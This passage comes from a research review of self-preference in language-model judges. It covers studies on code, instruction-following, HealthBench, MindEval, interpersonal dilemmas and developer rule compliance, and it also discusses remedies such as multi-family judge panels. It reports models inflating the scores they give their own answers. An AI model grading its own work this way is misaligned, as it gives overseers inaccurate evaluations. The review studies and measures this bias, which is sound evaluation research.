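On code, Llama 4 Maverick gave itself a bigger advantage in percentage points than GPT-oss-120B did, but its ratio is less than a quarter as large. The ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by its denominator. Gemma 3 4B marks nearly every failed instruction as met, whoever wrote the answer, so its ratio could not exceed 1.04 even if it missed all of its own failures. GPT-5's maximum ratio on code is above 50. A better judge can therefore look more biased by this measure. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on instructions rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 with more reasoning, while its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%.

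The ratio is also imprecise when a model has few failures. GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions and marked seven of them as met. One fewer such error would have lowered its ratio from 1.47 to 1.26, and one more would have raised it to 1.68. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

The benchmarks fall in the same order whether the two rates are compared by ratio or by difference. The median difference was 4.9 points for instructions, 12.2 for code and 0.5 for medical chat.

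GPT-5's code result could also reflect how hard its failures are to spot, since a strong programmer's bugs are subtle and a judge may miss them no matter who wrote the code. Pombal and colleagues tested this by restricting the comparison to tests that GPT-5 and one rival both failed. The ratio fell to 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, each based on fewer than 250 tests. Harder failures therefore explain only part of the original ratio of 20. The rest may have little to do with authorship as such, because the misunderstanding that produced a bug could also lead GPT-5 to overlook it.

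### A panel vote as the medical reference

No program can check whether a medical answer explains things clearly enough. For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five judges, one per family: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. This can hide the bias the ratio is meant to measure. Suppose an answer by GPT-oss-120B fails a criterion, and the other four judges split two against two. If GPT-oss-120B marks the criterion as met, the panel records a pass, and its mistake isn't counted.

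To measure the effect of including a judge's family in its reference, the researchers rebuilt each judge's reference without that family. The ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5, while the other ten judges' ratios changed by 0.02 or less. The median ratio rose to about 1.05, still the lowest of the three benchmarks.

Leaving a family out of the panel does not correct the panel's ordinary mistakes, which also hide bias. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of other models' failures, a true ratio of 2. If one in ten recorded failures is really a pass, and the judge passes all of those, the measured rates become 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 19% and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and the ratio drops to 1.3. Such errors are quite likely here, since four of the five panel members scored only 0.61 to 0.68 on HealthBench's own test of graders, where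 1 is perfect. Some of the gap between medical chat and code may come from the less accurate reference labels for medical chat.

Ratios below 1 have a similar problem, because a judge can appear stricter with its own answers than with other models' if its answers are weak and their failures are easy to catch. The Llama judges had ratios below 1 on medical answers, and Llama answers were the weakest on the benchmark, scoring 39 and 40 points out of 100 against 71 for GPT-5. But the Llama ratios barely moved (0.82 and 0.71) when the researchers compared each judge only with respondents in the same third of the ranking, so weak answers don't explain them. The same comparison moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen 3 235B from 1.12 to 0.95, so for judges this close to 1, whether they appear to favour themselves depends on the choice of comparison.

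### The shift in points

Leaderboards show scores, not error rates. Pombal and colleagues calculated a score shift for each judge and respondent on a 100-point scale. They subtracted the panel's score from the judge's, then subtracted the judge's average difference from the panel over all respondents. If a judge scores other respondents 3 points higher than the panel does and itself 7 points higher, its shift for itself is about 4 points.

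GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points, and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Gemma 3 4B also gave its two larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8 extra points and took 12.5 away from GPT-5. An inability to tell good answers from bad ones cannot fully explain these scores, because it would lead a judge to overrate weak respondents in general, and Gemma 3 4B gave the even weaker Llama answers only 1.6 and 0.5 extra points.

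The figures on judges overrating themselves are more mixed than the clear pattern the researchers describe. Seven of the 12 judges raised their own scores, one of them by an amount indistinguishable from zero, while Gemma 3 12B and GPT-oss-120B lowered theirs by 2.1 and 1.1 points. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points, but some of that may be deserved, since the two Claude judges, which have no tie to GPT-5, also rated it above the panel, by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

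A bonus of 4.6 points could not have changed GPT-5's rank, because GPT-5 led GPT-oss-120B by 8 points on the panel's scores. It would have mattered lower down, where the next five respondents were all within 6 points of one another.

### Which medical criteria raise it

HealthBench allows a finer comparison, because the same judges mark subjective and factual criteria for the same answers. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 judgments on 400 conversations. It predicts whether a judge makes a mistake in the respondent's favour, controlling for each judge's general leniency and each conversation's difficulty. It also estimates which criteria make that mistake more likely when judges mark their own answers.

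HealthBench labels its criteria by axis and by theme. An axis is the aspect of the answer that a criterion checks, such as accuracy or communication quality, and a theme is a kind of medical situation, such as an emergency referral. Each figure in the table is a multiplier on the odds of a mistake on the judge's own answer, beyond any change for other models' answers. The baseline is accuracy for axes and criteria without a theme for themes.

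| Type of criterion | Multiplier for the judge's own answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Theme: hedging | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Axis: communication quality | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.13 |
| Axis: instruction-following | 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.12 |
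| Criterion that describes a fault | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The researchers conclude that self-preference is especially strong on subjective topics such as communication and weaker on instruction-following, which is easier to verify. The results by theme partly support this. But whether a patient should go to hospital is closer to a medical fact than to a matter of taste, and the communication estimate is so uncertain that the true multiplier could be close to 1. The results by axis fit the claim badly. Communication quality is the most subjective axis, yet judges favoured themselves no more on it than on accuracy. The figure for instruction-following is a little lower, but its interval includes 1. The intervals are approximate and probably somewhat too narrow because of how the researchers fitted the model.

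Criteria about hedging produced about as much self-preference as criteria with no theme. If judges strongly rewarded their own family's caution, the hedging criteria should have produced more.

### The grading format

Pombal and colleagues also asked whether rubric grading is fairer than the alternatives, using IFEval and the nine open-weight judges. Each judge saw the same instructions in every format. In pairwise comparison, it picked the answer that met more of them. In direct scoring, it reported the fraction met, such as 2/3. In rubric grading, it marked the instructions one by one or all at once. The researchers took pairs in which one answer had actually met fewer instructions and counted how often the judge rated that answer equal or better. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, as before.

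Self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison, and about equal in direct scoring and rubric grading. The researchers suggest that a judge identifies its own answer more easily when a rival answer is beside it, but this is uncertain because the evidence for self-recognition is weak. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they marked one instruction at a time than when they marked them together. In the one-at-a-time format, at least 88% of the errors turned a loss into a tie, which is milder than turning it into a win.

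IFEval has only checkable instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which format is fairest for moral advice. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* adds some evidence from less checkable questions. Eight 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers on five broad criteria and ranked them in the same reply. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Terra may give low scores to all answers, since the score comparison doesn't adjust for how strict each judge is in general. An evaluator who looked only at the raw scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against itself.

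### General chat and mental-health support

A second study, *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), tested five models as both respondents and judges on two different kinds of benchmark. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MT-Bench consists of general questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The study also used 50 simulated patients from MindEval, each of whom talks to the model about their mental health for ten turns. The judge scores each session from 1 to 5 on empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Scoring these criteria is more like judging a value-laden response than checking a math answer.

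The researchers published the average score each judge gave each model, though they did not set out to compare self-preference on the two benchmarks. These averages are enough to repeat the four-number calculation from the Judge A example, with the other four judges as the outsiders. The table gives the excess in points and as a share of each scale, which spans 9 points on MT-Bench and 4 on MindEval.

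| Judge | MT-Bench | Share of scale | MindEval | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 6% | 1.25 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.80 | 20% | 1.01 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 5% | 0.37 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 6% | 0.35 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.96 | 11% | 0.10 | 2% |
| Average | 0.85 | 9% | 0.62 | 15% |

On average, the excess is a larger share of the scale on the mental-health benchmark. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accounts for nearly all of that difference, and without it the averages are 10% and 11%. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with a sizeable excess on general questions and almost none on therapy sessions.

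Some of these figures do not reflect favouritism. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 on MT-Bench, while the other judges put its answers last by a wide margin. Its excess comes mostly from failing to tell weak answers from strong ones, the uncertainty problem that Roytburg and colleagues described. The evidence of favouritism is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its wide spread of marks on MindEval exaggerates its lead, and three of the other four judges also put its sessions first. But Gemini 3 Flash, which spreads its marks about as widely, placed Claude's sessions 0.77 points above GPT-5.2's, while Claude placed them 1.45 above.

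Zhu and colleagues mainly studied how much judges differ for any reason. They split each score into the average the whole panel would give the model, the difficulty of the question, chance variation in the particular answer, the judge's offset from the panel, and noise. The typical judge offset was 0.6 to 1.0 points on MT-Bench and 0.4 to 0.7 on MindEval, depending on the model being judged. These offsets were 6% to 11% of the scale on MT-Bench and 9% to 18% on MindEval, so judges disagreed more about therapy sessions relative to the scale. A judge's severity also did not carry over between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

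Yet the rankings were steadier on MindEval, where four of the five judges put the models in the same order. On MT-Bench, the judges put three different models first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a specialised rubric may leave less room for stylistic self-preference. A simpler explanation is that the models' scores are further apart on MindEval. On the panel's averages, the top three models on MT-Bench are within 0.14 points of each other on a nine-point range, while the winner on MindEval leads by 0.5 on a four-point range. Claude already led on MindEval, so its large bonus to itself could not change the order.

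Adding questions does not remove a judge's offset, because the same offset applies to every question. Zhu and colleagues therefore rotate judges across successive answers, so that each judge scores an equal share. With five judge calls per MT-Bench question, a single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated runs, and rotation lowered this to 20% with the same number of calls. But rotation only reproduces the panel's average, so if the five judges are also the five respondents, a fifth of every model's score still comes from itself.

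### Whether subjectivity alone raises it

The evidence so far suggests that judges do not reliably favour themselves more on subjective criteria than on checkable ones. Comparing a subjective benchmark with a checkable one is a weak test because the two also differ in length, difficulty, scale and reference. A better test keeps the answers and judges fixed and changes only how subjective the criterion is. The axes in HealthBench come closest to this, and the judges there favoured themselves as much on accuracy as on communication quality.

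Dropping the criteria altogether also made little difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had the same eight judges rank the same answers to a random 100 of its questions on overall quality, with no criteria. The average judge placed its own answer 1.26 places higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.22 places with the criteria on all 620 questions. However, the five criteria were broad enough that they already left the judges plenty of freedom to define quality for themselves.

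The story-ingredient experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* had no checkable criterion, and the self-preference disappeared under its controls. On originality, perhaps the most subjective of its four scales, the eight judges whose scores varied enough to compare marked their own selections 0.13 points lower on a seven-point scale. Those selections contained no text by the models, so the design would miss any effect of subjectivity that comes only from giving judges more freedom to reward familiar wording or their own style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did test the models' own prose and found more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, but the older summarisation sets may explain that difference.

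Self-preference seems to depend more on which model is judging than on the subject. In the medical study, average self-preference ranged from 0.9 places in radiology to 1.5 in family medicine, a spread that randomly shuffling the specialty labels could easily produce. Across the eight judges, it ranged from 0.3 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can't infer from the subject how partial a judge will be about family secrets. The reversals of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 between MT-Bench and MindEval suggest that a judge's record on other subjects isn't a safe guide either.

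## Moral dilemmas, interpersonal conflicts and rules of conduct

Among studies of moral and personal questions, *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to the case of the father's secret. In it, 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, answered 100 interpersonal dilemmas and then judged one another's answers.

The dilemmas began as one-sentence scenarios from EmoBench, a hand-written test of emotional intelligence. One closely resembles the dilemma about the father's secret: Sarah learns that her younger brother has trouble with bullies at school, and he begs her not to tell their parents. Each of the 20 models expanded five scenarios into longer first-person stories that end by asking for advice. Not all of them force a choice between values. In one, the writer has insulted a best friend's boyfriend and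 wants to win back her trust, which is mostly a question of how to do it. The judges also seem to have considered more than values. Zhao and colleagues analysed 1,000 of their explanations and found that judges preferred answers that were practical, clear and well structured, much as they might in ordinary helpfulness grading.

Each model answered all 100 dilemmas, with a suggested limit of 250 words per answer. The judges compared each answer only with that of a common opponent, Qwen1.5-32B, in both orders and without the option of a tie. The researchers turned these verdicts into a score from 0 to 100, the respondent's estimated win rate against the common opponent. They pooled the votes of all 20 judges to get a council score for each model. A model's self-preference is its score under its own judging minus its council score.

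### What 20 judges gave themselves

Twelve of the 20 judges scored themselves higher than the council scored them, six lower, and two the same. The average excess was 3 points, and Zhao and colleagues call the effect slight. The table shows the differences in points for eight of the judges. The last column uses only the comparisons in which a judge chose the same answer in both orders.

| Judge | Council score | Same choice in both orders | Self-preference, all votes | Self-preference, consistent votes |
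|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 50.8% | +8 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 74.6% | −8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.1 | 51.1% | +11 | +24 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.5 | 39.7% | +11 | +24 |
| Mistral Large | 33.9 | 72.5% | −7 | −7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 | 26.1% | +21 | +55 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.9 | 53.6% | −6 | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6 | 52.3% | +14 | −2 |
| Average of all 20 | | 49.2% | +3 | +7 |

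Twelve positive results from 20 judges are weak evidence of a general tendency. Two judges had a result of zero. One was Qwen1.5-32B, which was the common opponent and probably scored 50 against itself by construction. If each of the other 18 judges had been equally likely to have a positive or negative result, at least 12 would have been positive about 12% of the time.

The measure also doesn't separate favouritism from general leniency. It compares only the judge's score for itself with the council's score for that judge, whereas the Judge A example needed four numbers. A judge that rates the common opponent's answers poorly will therefore seem lenient to everyone. Claude 3 Sonnet scored only one of the 20 respondents lower than the council did, so some of its 11 points are probably general leniency. Mistral Large scored 15 of the 20 lower than the council did, so its −7 may reflect general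 severity.

Position bias also distorts the figures. A judge that always picks the first answer gives every respondent one win and one loss per dilemma, for a score of 50, so a weak model with this habit will seem to favour itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came last with answers that averaged only 115 words, scored itself 14 points higher than the council did, but the gap disappeared when the researchers kept only its consistent votes.

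Position bias also seems to affect Llama 3 8B, whose own score of about 51 is what a judge choosing purely by position would produce. It is not the whole explanation, because the model's excess grew to 55 points on the consistent votes. Those votes cover only about a quarter of its comparisons, though, and the pairs on which an erratic judge is consistent may be unusual.

GPT-4o's 8 points are harder to explain away. Its council score was above 50, so position bias should have lowered the score it gave itself, and it was about as consistent as the average judge. It ranked itself first, whereas 15 of the 20 judges ranked Qwen1.5-110B first. GPT-4o could still have been right about the quality of its answers, because the council's ranking is only the opinion of 20 models.

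### Leaving out the self-grades

When Zhao and colleagues left out the verdicts in which a model judged its own answers, the ranking stayed broadly the same. They conclude that a large council neutralises its members' self-preference.

Self-preference changes the council ranking little, mostly because each model casts only one of the 20 votes on its own answers. Llama 3 8B's excess of 21 points adds about 1.1 points to its council score, and an excess of 3 points adds less than 0.2. Without the self-grades, Llama 3 8B would drop from 30.0 to about 28.9, just below Mistral Medium. The gaps between most other models are too wide for such a change to alter their order. In a panel of five judges, a 21-point excess would add more than 4 points.

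Excluding self-grades also does not remove any family preference. The council included four OpenAI models, three Claude models and three Qwen models, and each still judged the others in its family.

The researchers found the most family preference among the Llama 3 models. This result overstates family preference because only two Llama models took part, which made two of the four scores within the family self-grades. However, Llama 3 8B was the only judge to rank Llama 3 70B first. Llama judges had shown no family preference on more ordinary requests in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Among the Mistral models, Mistral Large and Mistral Medium marked down themselves and other Mistral models, while Mixtral 8x7B did the opposite.

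Some of the strongest preferences were between models from different families. Mixtral 8x7B's scores for Llama 3 70B were 22 points above the council's, a larger excess than any judge gave itself, while Llama 3 70B's scores for Mixtral were 8 points below the council's. Because the two models are unrelated, the 22-point excess shows how far judges can differ on interpersonal advice without any favouritism.

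### The conjecture about the common opponent

Qwen1.5-110B came first on the dilemmas with 65.6 points, ahead of GPT-4o with 59.2, although it ranked only twentieth on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. Every model's answers were compared with those of Qwen1.5-32B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen1.5-110B, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this helped the larger model. It may write similar but better answers than the smaller one, and so beat it reliably. They call this possible effect successor bias.

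The common opponent's relation to Qwen1.5-110B matters because the judges never compared Qwen1.5-110B with GPT-4o directly. The researchers estimated such comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of winning multiply. Against the common opponent, Qwen1.5-110B's odds are 65.6 ÷ 34.4, or about 1.91, and GPT-4o's are 59.2 ÷ 40.8, or about 1.45. Dividing the first by the second gives Qwen1.5-110B odds of about 1.31 against GPT-4o, a predicted win rate of 57%. If Qwen1.5-110B is especially good at beating its own relative, this prediction is too high.

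When every model is compared with the same opponent, a judge's family preference can also put models outside the opponent's family at a disadvantage. A Qwen judge that favours Qwen answers has no family reason to prefer one Qwen model over another, but it will mark down GPT-4o's answer when comparing it with Qwen1.5-32B's. This cannot be the main reason for Qwen1.5-110B's lead, because most of the judges that ranked it first were unrelated to Qwen. The same objection does not rule out the successor conjecture, since an unrelated judge could also prefer the better of two similar answers.

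The researchers first tried GPT-4 as the common opponent on 5% of the data. Its answers were short, the other models beat it very often, and the scores bunched together, so the researchers switched to a model from the middle of the ranking. They speculate about successor bias but did not test it with several opponents because they considered that beyond their budget.

### People who disagreed about advice

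To compare the council with human judges, Zhao and colleagues recruited 142 participants, kept the 102 who passed attention checks, and had them choose between answers by nine of the models. They collected 1,343 ratings, about 11 for each pair. The council's and the participants' rankings of the nine models had a correlation of 0.92.

Agreement on individual answers was much lower. Two people agreed 51.9% of the time, and a person agreed with the council's majority verdict 54.2% of the time. If these figures count only which answer each side preferred, as the study's other agreement measures do, agreement by chance would be 50%. A ranking can still be stable in such data because it averages many verdicts and small advantages add up.

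This makes human judgments a weak reference for measuring self-preference. The researchers compared each judge with the council rather than with the participants, and the human data would hardly have allowed a finer comparison. If 11 people split six to five over an answer to Sarah's problem, their majority cannot establish that the extra credit GPT-4o gave its own answer was undeserved.

### Models that grade compliance with their developers' rules

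Some moral grading relies on written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the rules that developers publish for their behavior. It used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's DeepMind. Each of the 16 models received 2,360 prompts, 20 per statement. A judge saw one statement, with examples of good and bad answers, and marked each response as compliant or not.

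Their main measure deliberately has each developer's model judge itself. They argue that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when it grades itself. Anthropic scored 0.816 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, OpenAI 0.759 with GPT-4.1 and Google 0.64 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the judges had favoured themselves, the true scores would be even lower, so self-preference would not weaken a finding that the models break their own rules.

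It could distort the order of the three developers. The researchers also averaged the verdicts of all three judges and report that the averages were similar to the own-judge scores. In their summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scores 79% on OpenAI's, but they do not say which judges produced these figures. If these are the three-judge averages, both models scored themselves lower than the panel did, by about 2 and 3 points.

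A judge scoring its own answers below the panel's scores does not show that it is impartial, because a strict judge can mark other models down even further. GPT-4.1 was the strictest of the three judges overall. According to an appendix, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave slightly higher scores to their own answers on their own developer's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average judge, but somewhat harsher on Anthropic's rules. The accompanying chart averages each judge's severity over all respondents, so it cannot show how much any judge favored its own answers.

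The judges' severity may matter more than their self-preference. Two judges could differ by more than 9 points when scoring the same model on the same rules, a larger gap than Anthropic's 5.7-point lead over OpenAI. Google's last place is less in doubt, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and still gave itself the lowest score of the three.

GPT-4.1 drafted the prompts, answered them and rated its own answers from 1 to 5. Ahmed and colleagues then used those ratings to choose 20 prompts per statement, so as to include both good and bad answers. Some prompts were therefore chosen because GPT-4.1 had answered them badly, which probably makes the test harder for GPT-4.1 than for the other models.

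Human raters could not settle the matter. Three annotators each labelled the same 60 responses, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly every answer gets the same label, because chance agreement is also high. For example, two annotators who independently mark 90% of responses as compliant would agree on about 82% of them by chance. The model judges agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but this is a low standard given how little the annotators agreed.

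### When a rule describes one family's manner

Under one of OpenAI's rules, refusals should usually be a single sentence, with no preaching. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all declined to write a fake recruiter's message that would trick a named man into handing over personal details. GPT-4.1 declined in a few words, while Claude and Gemini explained at length why the request was wrong. All three judges marked GPT-4.1's answer as compliant and the other two as non-compliant, so Claude and Gemini both failed their own answers.

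Most models did poorly on this rule and the GPT models did well, but the rule describes how GPT models refuse, which can explain the gap without favouritism by the judges. On a leaderboard built from such rules, a model family can gain from its style of writing even if every judge is impartial.

Judges can also agree on a verdict that isn't sensible. Another OpenAI rule requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if done badly and to give only generic guidance with a disclaimer. A user asked how to give CPR to an unconscious friend beside a pool while an ambulance was on its way. All three models explained the steps, and all three judges marked the responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, which the judges applied too literally. Using judges from three developers did not expose the problem,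 because all three put the rule's wording ahead of its purpose.

Rules can also contradict each other. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, had a model look for conflicts between them, and confirmed by hand five of the 13 it flagged. In one conflict, a user asks a model to add comments to broken code and return only the code. One rule forbids changes that the user did not request, and another requires code that runs. A judge given only one of these rules will fail an answer for obeying the other. In the case of the father's secret, a rule about respecting privacy and a rule about supporting families could conflict in the same way, and the winner would depend on which rule the evaluator chose.

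According to Xie and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that force a trade-off between values and measured how much leading models disagreed, on the theory that disagreement points to gaps in the rules. Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because of their training rather than because a rule is faulty. They add that disagreement will not reveal a faulty rule if all the models resolve it in the same way. Models trained under different rules may also grade by different priorities, which can be mistaken for family preference.

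### Recording a choice or rating an answer

Some judges in studies of moral dilemmas only record what the respondent chose, without rating the answer. In the case of the father's secret, such a judge would label Answer B "keep the promise" and Answer A "no clear choice". Whether the judge agrees with keeping the promise should not affect these labels.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families responded to 20 established moral dilemmas. In one part of the study, they stated their decisions in free text, and a separate judge marked each decision as following the greater good, following a moral rule, or making no clear commitment. Judges from two families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions both scored and never recorded opposite choices. The median correlation between the recorded choices and the respondents' own numerical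 ratings of the options was 0.87.

This level of agreement is very different from the 51.9% between people choosing the better advice. A judge has little chance to favour its own family when it only records which option a response chose, because it isn't scoring the response. Favouritism could more easily affect whether the judge decides that a response made a choice at all. An answer such as "I'd lean towards keeping your promise, though you know your family best" could count either way, and a judge might read more commitment into familiar phrasing. Huang checked for this kind of error by swapping the order of the options, repeating judgments and reviewing hard cases by hand.

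Huang also shows why a yes-or-no format is risky for moral questions. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly tended to answer "no", whether the question asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it. GPT-5.6-Luna had hardly any bias towards a particular word, but favoured the affirmative verdict even when the options had neutral labels such as A and B. Both models were answering dilemmas rather than grading responses. If judges that mark responses as compliant or not have the same tendencies, this could explain some of the differences in severity, though it would affect responses from the judge's own model family and from other families alike.

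Other judges do both jobs. For D2VBench (2026), by Hao, Cao and colleagues, 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese come with four possible actions each. In one, a pesticide dealer must choose between a ban on toxic products and the family trade. The respondent answers freely, and two judges, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, match the answer to one or more of the four actions. They then check how many of about 13 points, which people have written for each action, the answer covers. The basic score is

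(points covered ÷ points available) × 100

The matching step is close to Huang's task. Counting the points requires more judgment, because an answer may only hint at a consequence or a risk. With 13 points, crediting one extra point adds 7.7 to the score for that action, before the researchers weight the actions. Self-preference or family preference in this count would most affect the scores of GLM or Qwen models. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored highest in every category of values, and family preference cannot explain that lead, since neither judge comes from OpenAI.

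People set the points here, so a Qwen judge has less freedom to reward its own priorities than the council's judges had. Self-preference is most likely to affect full moral rating, where the judge decides both what matters and how well an answer addresses it.

### Judges that describe a personality

A judge may also describe an answer's manner without saying whether it is good. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a toolkit that measures the personality of models from pairs of their answers. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash in their experiments, says which answer in a pair shows more of a trait, such as confidence, politeness or a habit of refusing. Their measure of a trait is

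strength = κ × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge finds a difference, and κ is Cohen's kappa between the judge's choices and a second set of choices. If the second set always picks the answer written by Claude, a high strength means that Claude models show the trait more than others. If it consists of people's votes, a high strength means that people tend to favour the trait.

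Family preference could make a judge too quick to assign favorable traits to answers from its own family. For example, a Gemini judge might too readily describe Gemini answers as "more factually correct", whereas calling them "longer" would not favor them. An evaluator can look for this bias by having a judge from another family describe the same pairs, then checking whether Gemini's favorable traits become less pronounced while its neutral ones stay the same.

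The toolkit also gives some evidence of what judges reward. On MultiPref, where people and GPT-4 Turbo chose between the same answers, GPT-4 Turbo's choices were slightly more associated with formal language (strength 0.17) than those of any of four groups of people (0.10 to 0.13). They were also slightly more associated with structured formatting (0.29, against 0.22 to 0.26).

### Setting the sizes side by side

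The table puts these results next to some of those from ordinary helpfulness grading and mental-health support.

| Study | Material | What the figure measures | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Interpersonal dilemmas | Judge's win rate for itself minus the council's | 3 points on average, from −8 to 21 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Rules of conduct | Judge's pass rate for itself, compared with other judges' | Slightly positive for two of three judges |
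| Zhu and colleagues | Mental-health support | Judge's lead for itself minus the lead other judges give it, as a share of the scale | 15% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | General questions | The same | 9% on average |
| Zheng and colleagues | General questions | Judge's win rate for itself compared with people's | 10% higher for GPT-4, 25% for Claude-v1 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | General requests | Judge's win rate for itself minus a panel's | 4.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B, −2.2 for Qwen2.5-72B |
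| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Open-ended requests and summaries | Extra marks at equal human ratings | About 0.02, where most averages are 0.90 to 1.0 |
| Awuni and colleagues | General requests | Extra support for the judge's family | 6.7 points on average |

Only the two rows from Zhu and colleagues can be compared directly, because they share the same judges and method. One judge accounts for nearly all the difference between them. The council's figure is most similar to the win-rate differences from Zheng and colleagues and from Chen, Wang and colleagues, but these measurements use different rivals and references, either of which can change the result. The 0.02 is in marks, so it cannot be compared with percentage points of wins. The 6.7 points measure the credit a judge gives to models in its family, not to itself. None of the studies in the table measured the same judges in the same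 way on both moral dilemmas and helpfulness.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The two GPT models favoured their own answers in both studies. Claude 3 Sonnet hardly favoured itself on the more ordinary requests but did so by 11 points on the dilemmas, while Llama 3 8B marked itself down on the ordinary requests and favoured itself by 21 points on the dilemmas. These increases are consistent with dilemmas encouraging self-preference, but they may also reflect a difference in method. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression adjusts for a judge's generosity, whereas the council's measure does not, and Claude 3 Sonnet was generous to nearly every model. GPT-4 changed in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues suspected it of self-preference, but on the dilemmas it scored itself 6 points lower than the council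 did.

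## What reduces the effect

In the two-by-two example, the judge scored its own answers 1.3 points above the others, 0.5 because it wrote them and 0.8 because they agreed with its values. A remedy can reduce either part, both or neither. Researchers have mostly tested remedies on code, news summaries and general requests, so the remedies' effect on the agreement part has to be inferred from how each one works.

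### Panels of judges from several families

Averaging scores across a panel dilutes the favouritism of any one judge. Suppose five judges from five families score the answers in the example, and only one gives credit for its own authorship. If two of the other four put the promise first and two put the siblings first, their preferences cancel, and the gap falls to 1.3 ÷ 5 = 0.26. If all four put the promise first, the gap is (1.3 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 0.9. The authorship part falls to 0.1 in both cases, but in the second the agreement part stays at 0.8, and the result looks neutral because the judges agree. The second case is realistic, since the models in *Right vs. Right* shared strong preferences between values.

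Pombal and colleagues tested a five-family majority vote on the benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. The table gives their ratio of wrong passes for a model's failures to wrong passes for unrelated models' failures, both when each model judged itself and when the panel judged it.

| Model | Code, judging itself | Code, panel | Instructions, judging itself | Instructions, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
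| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

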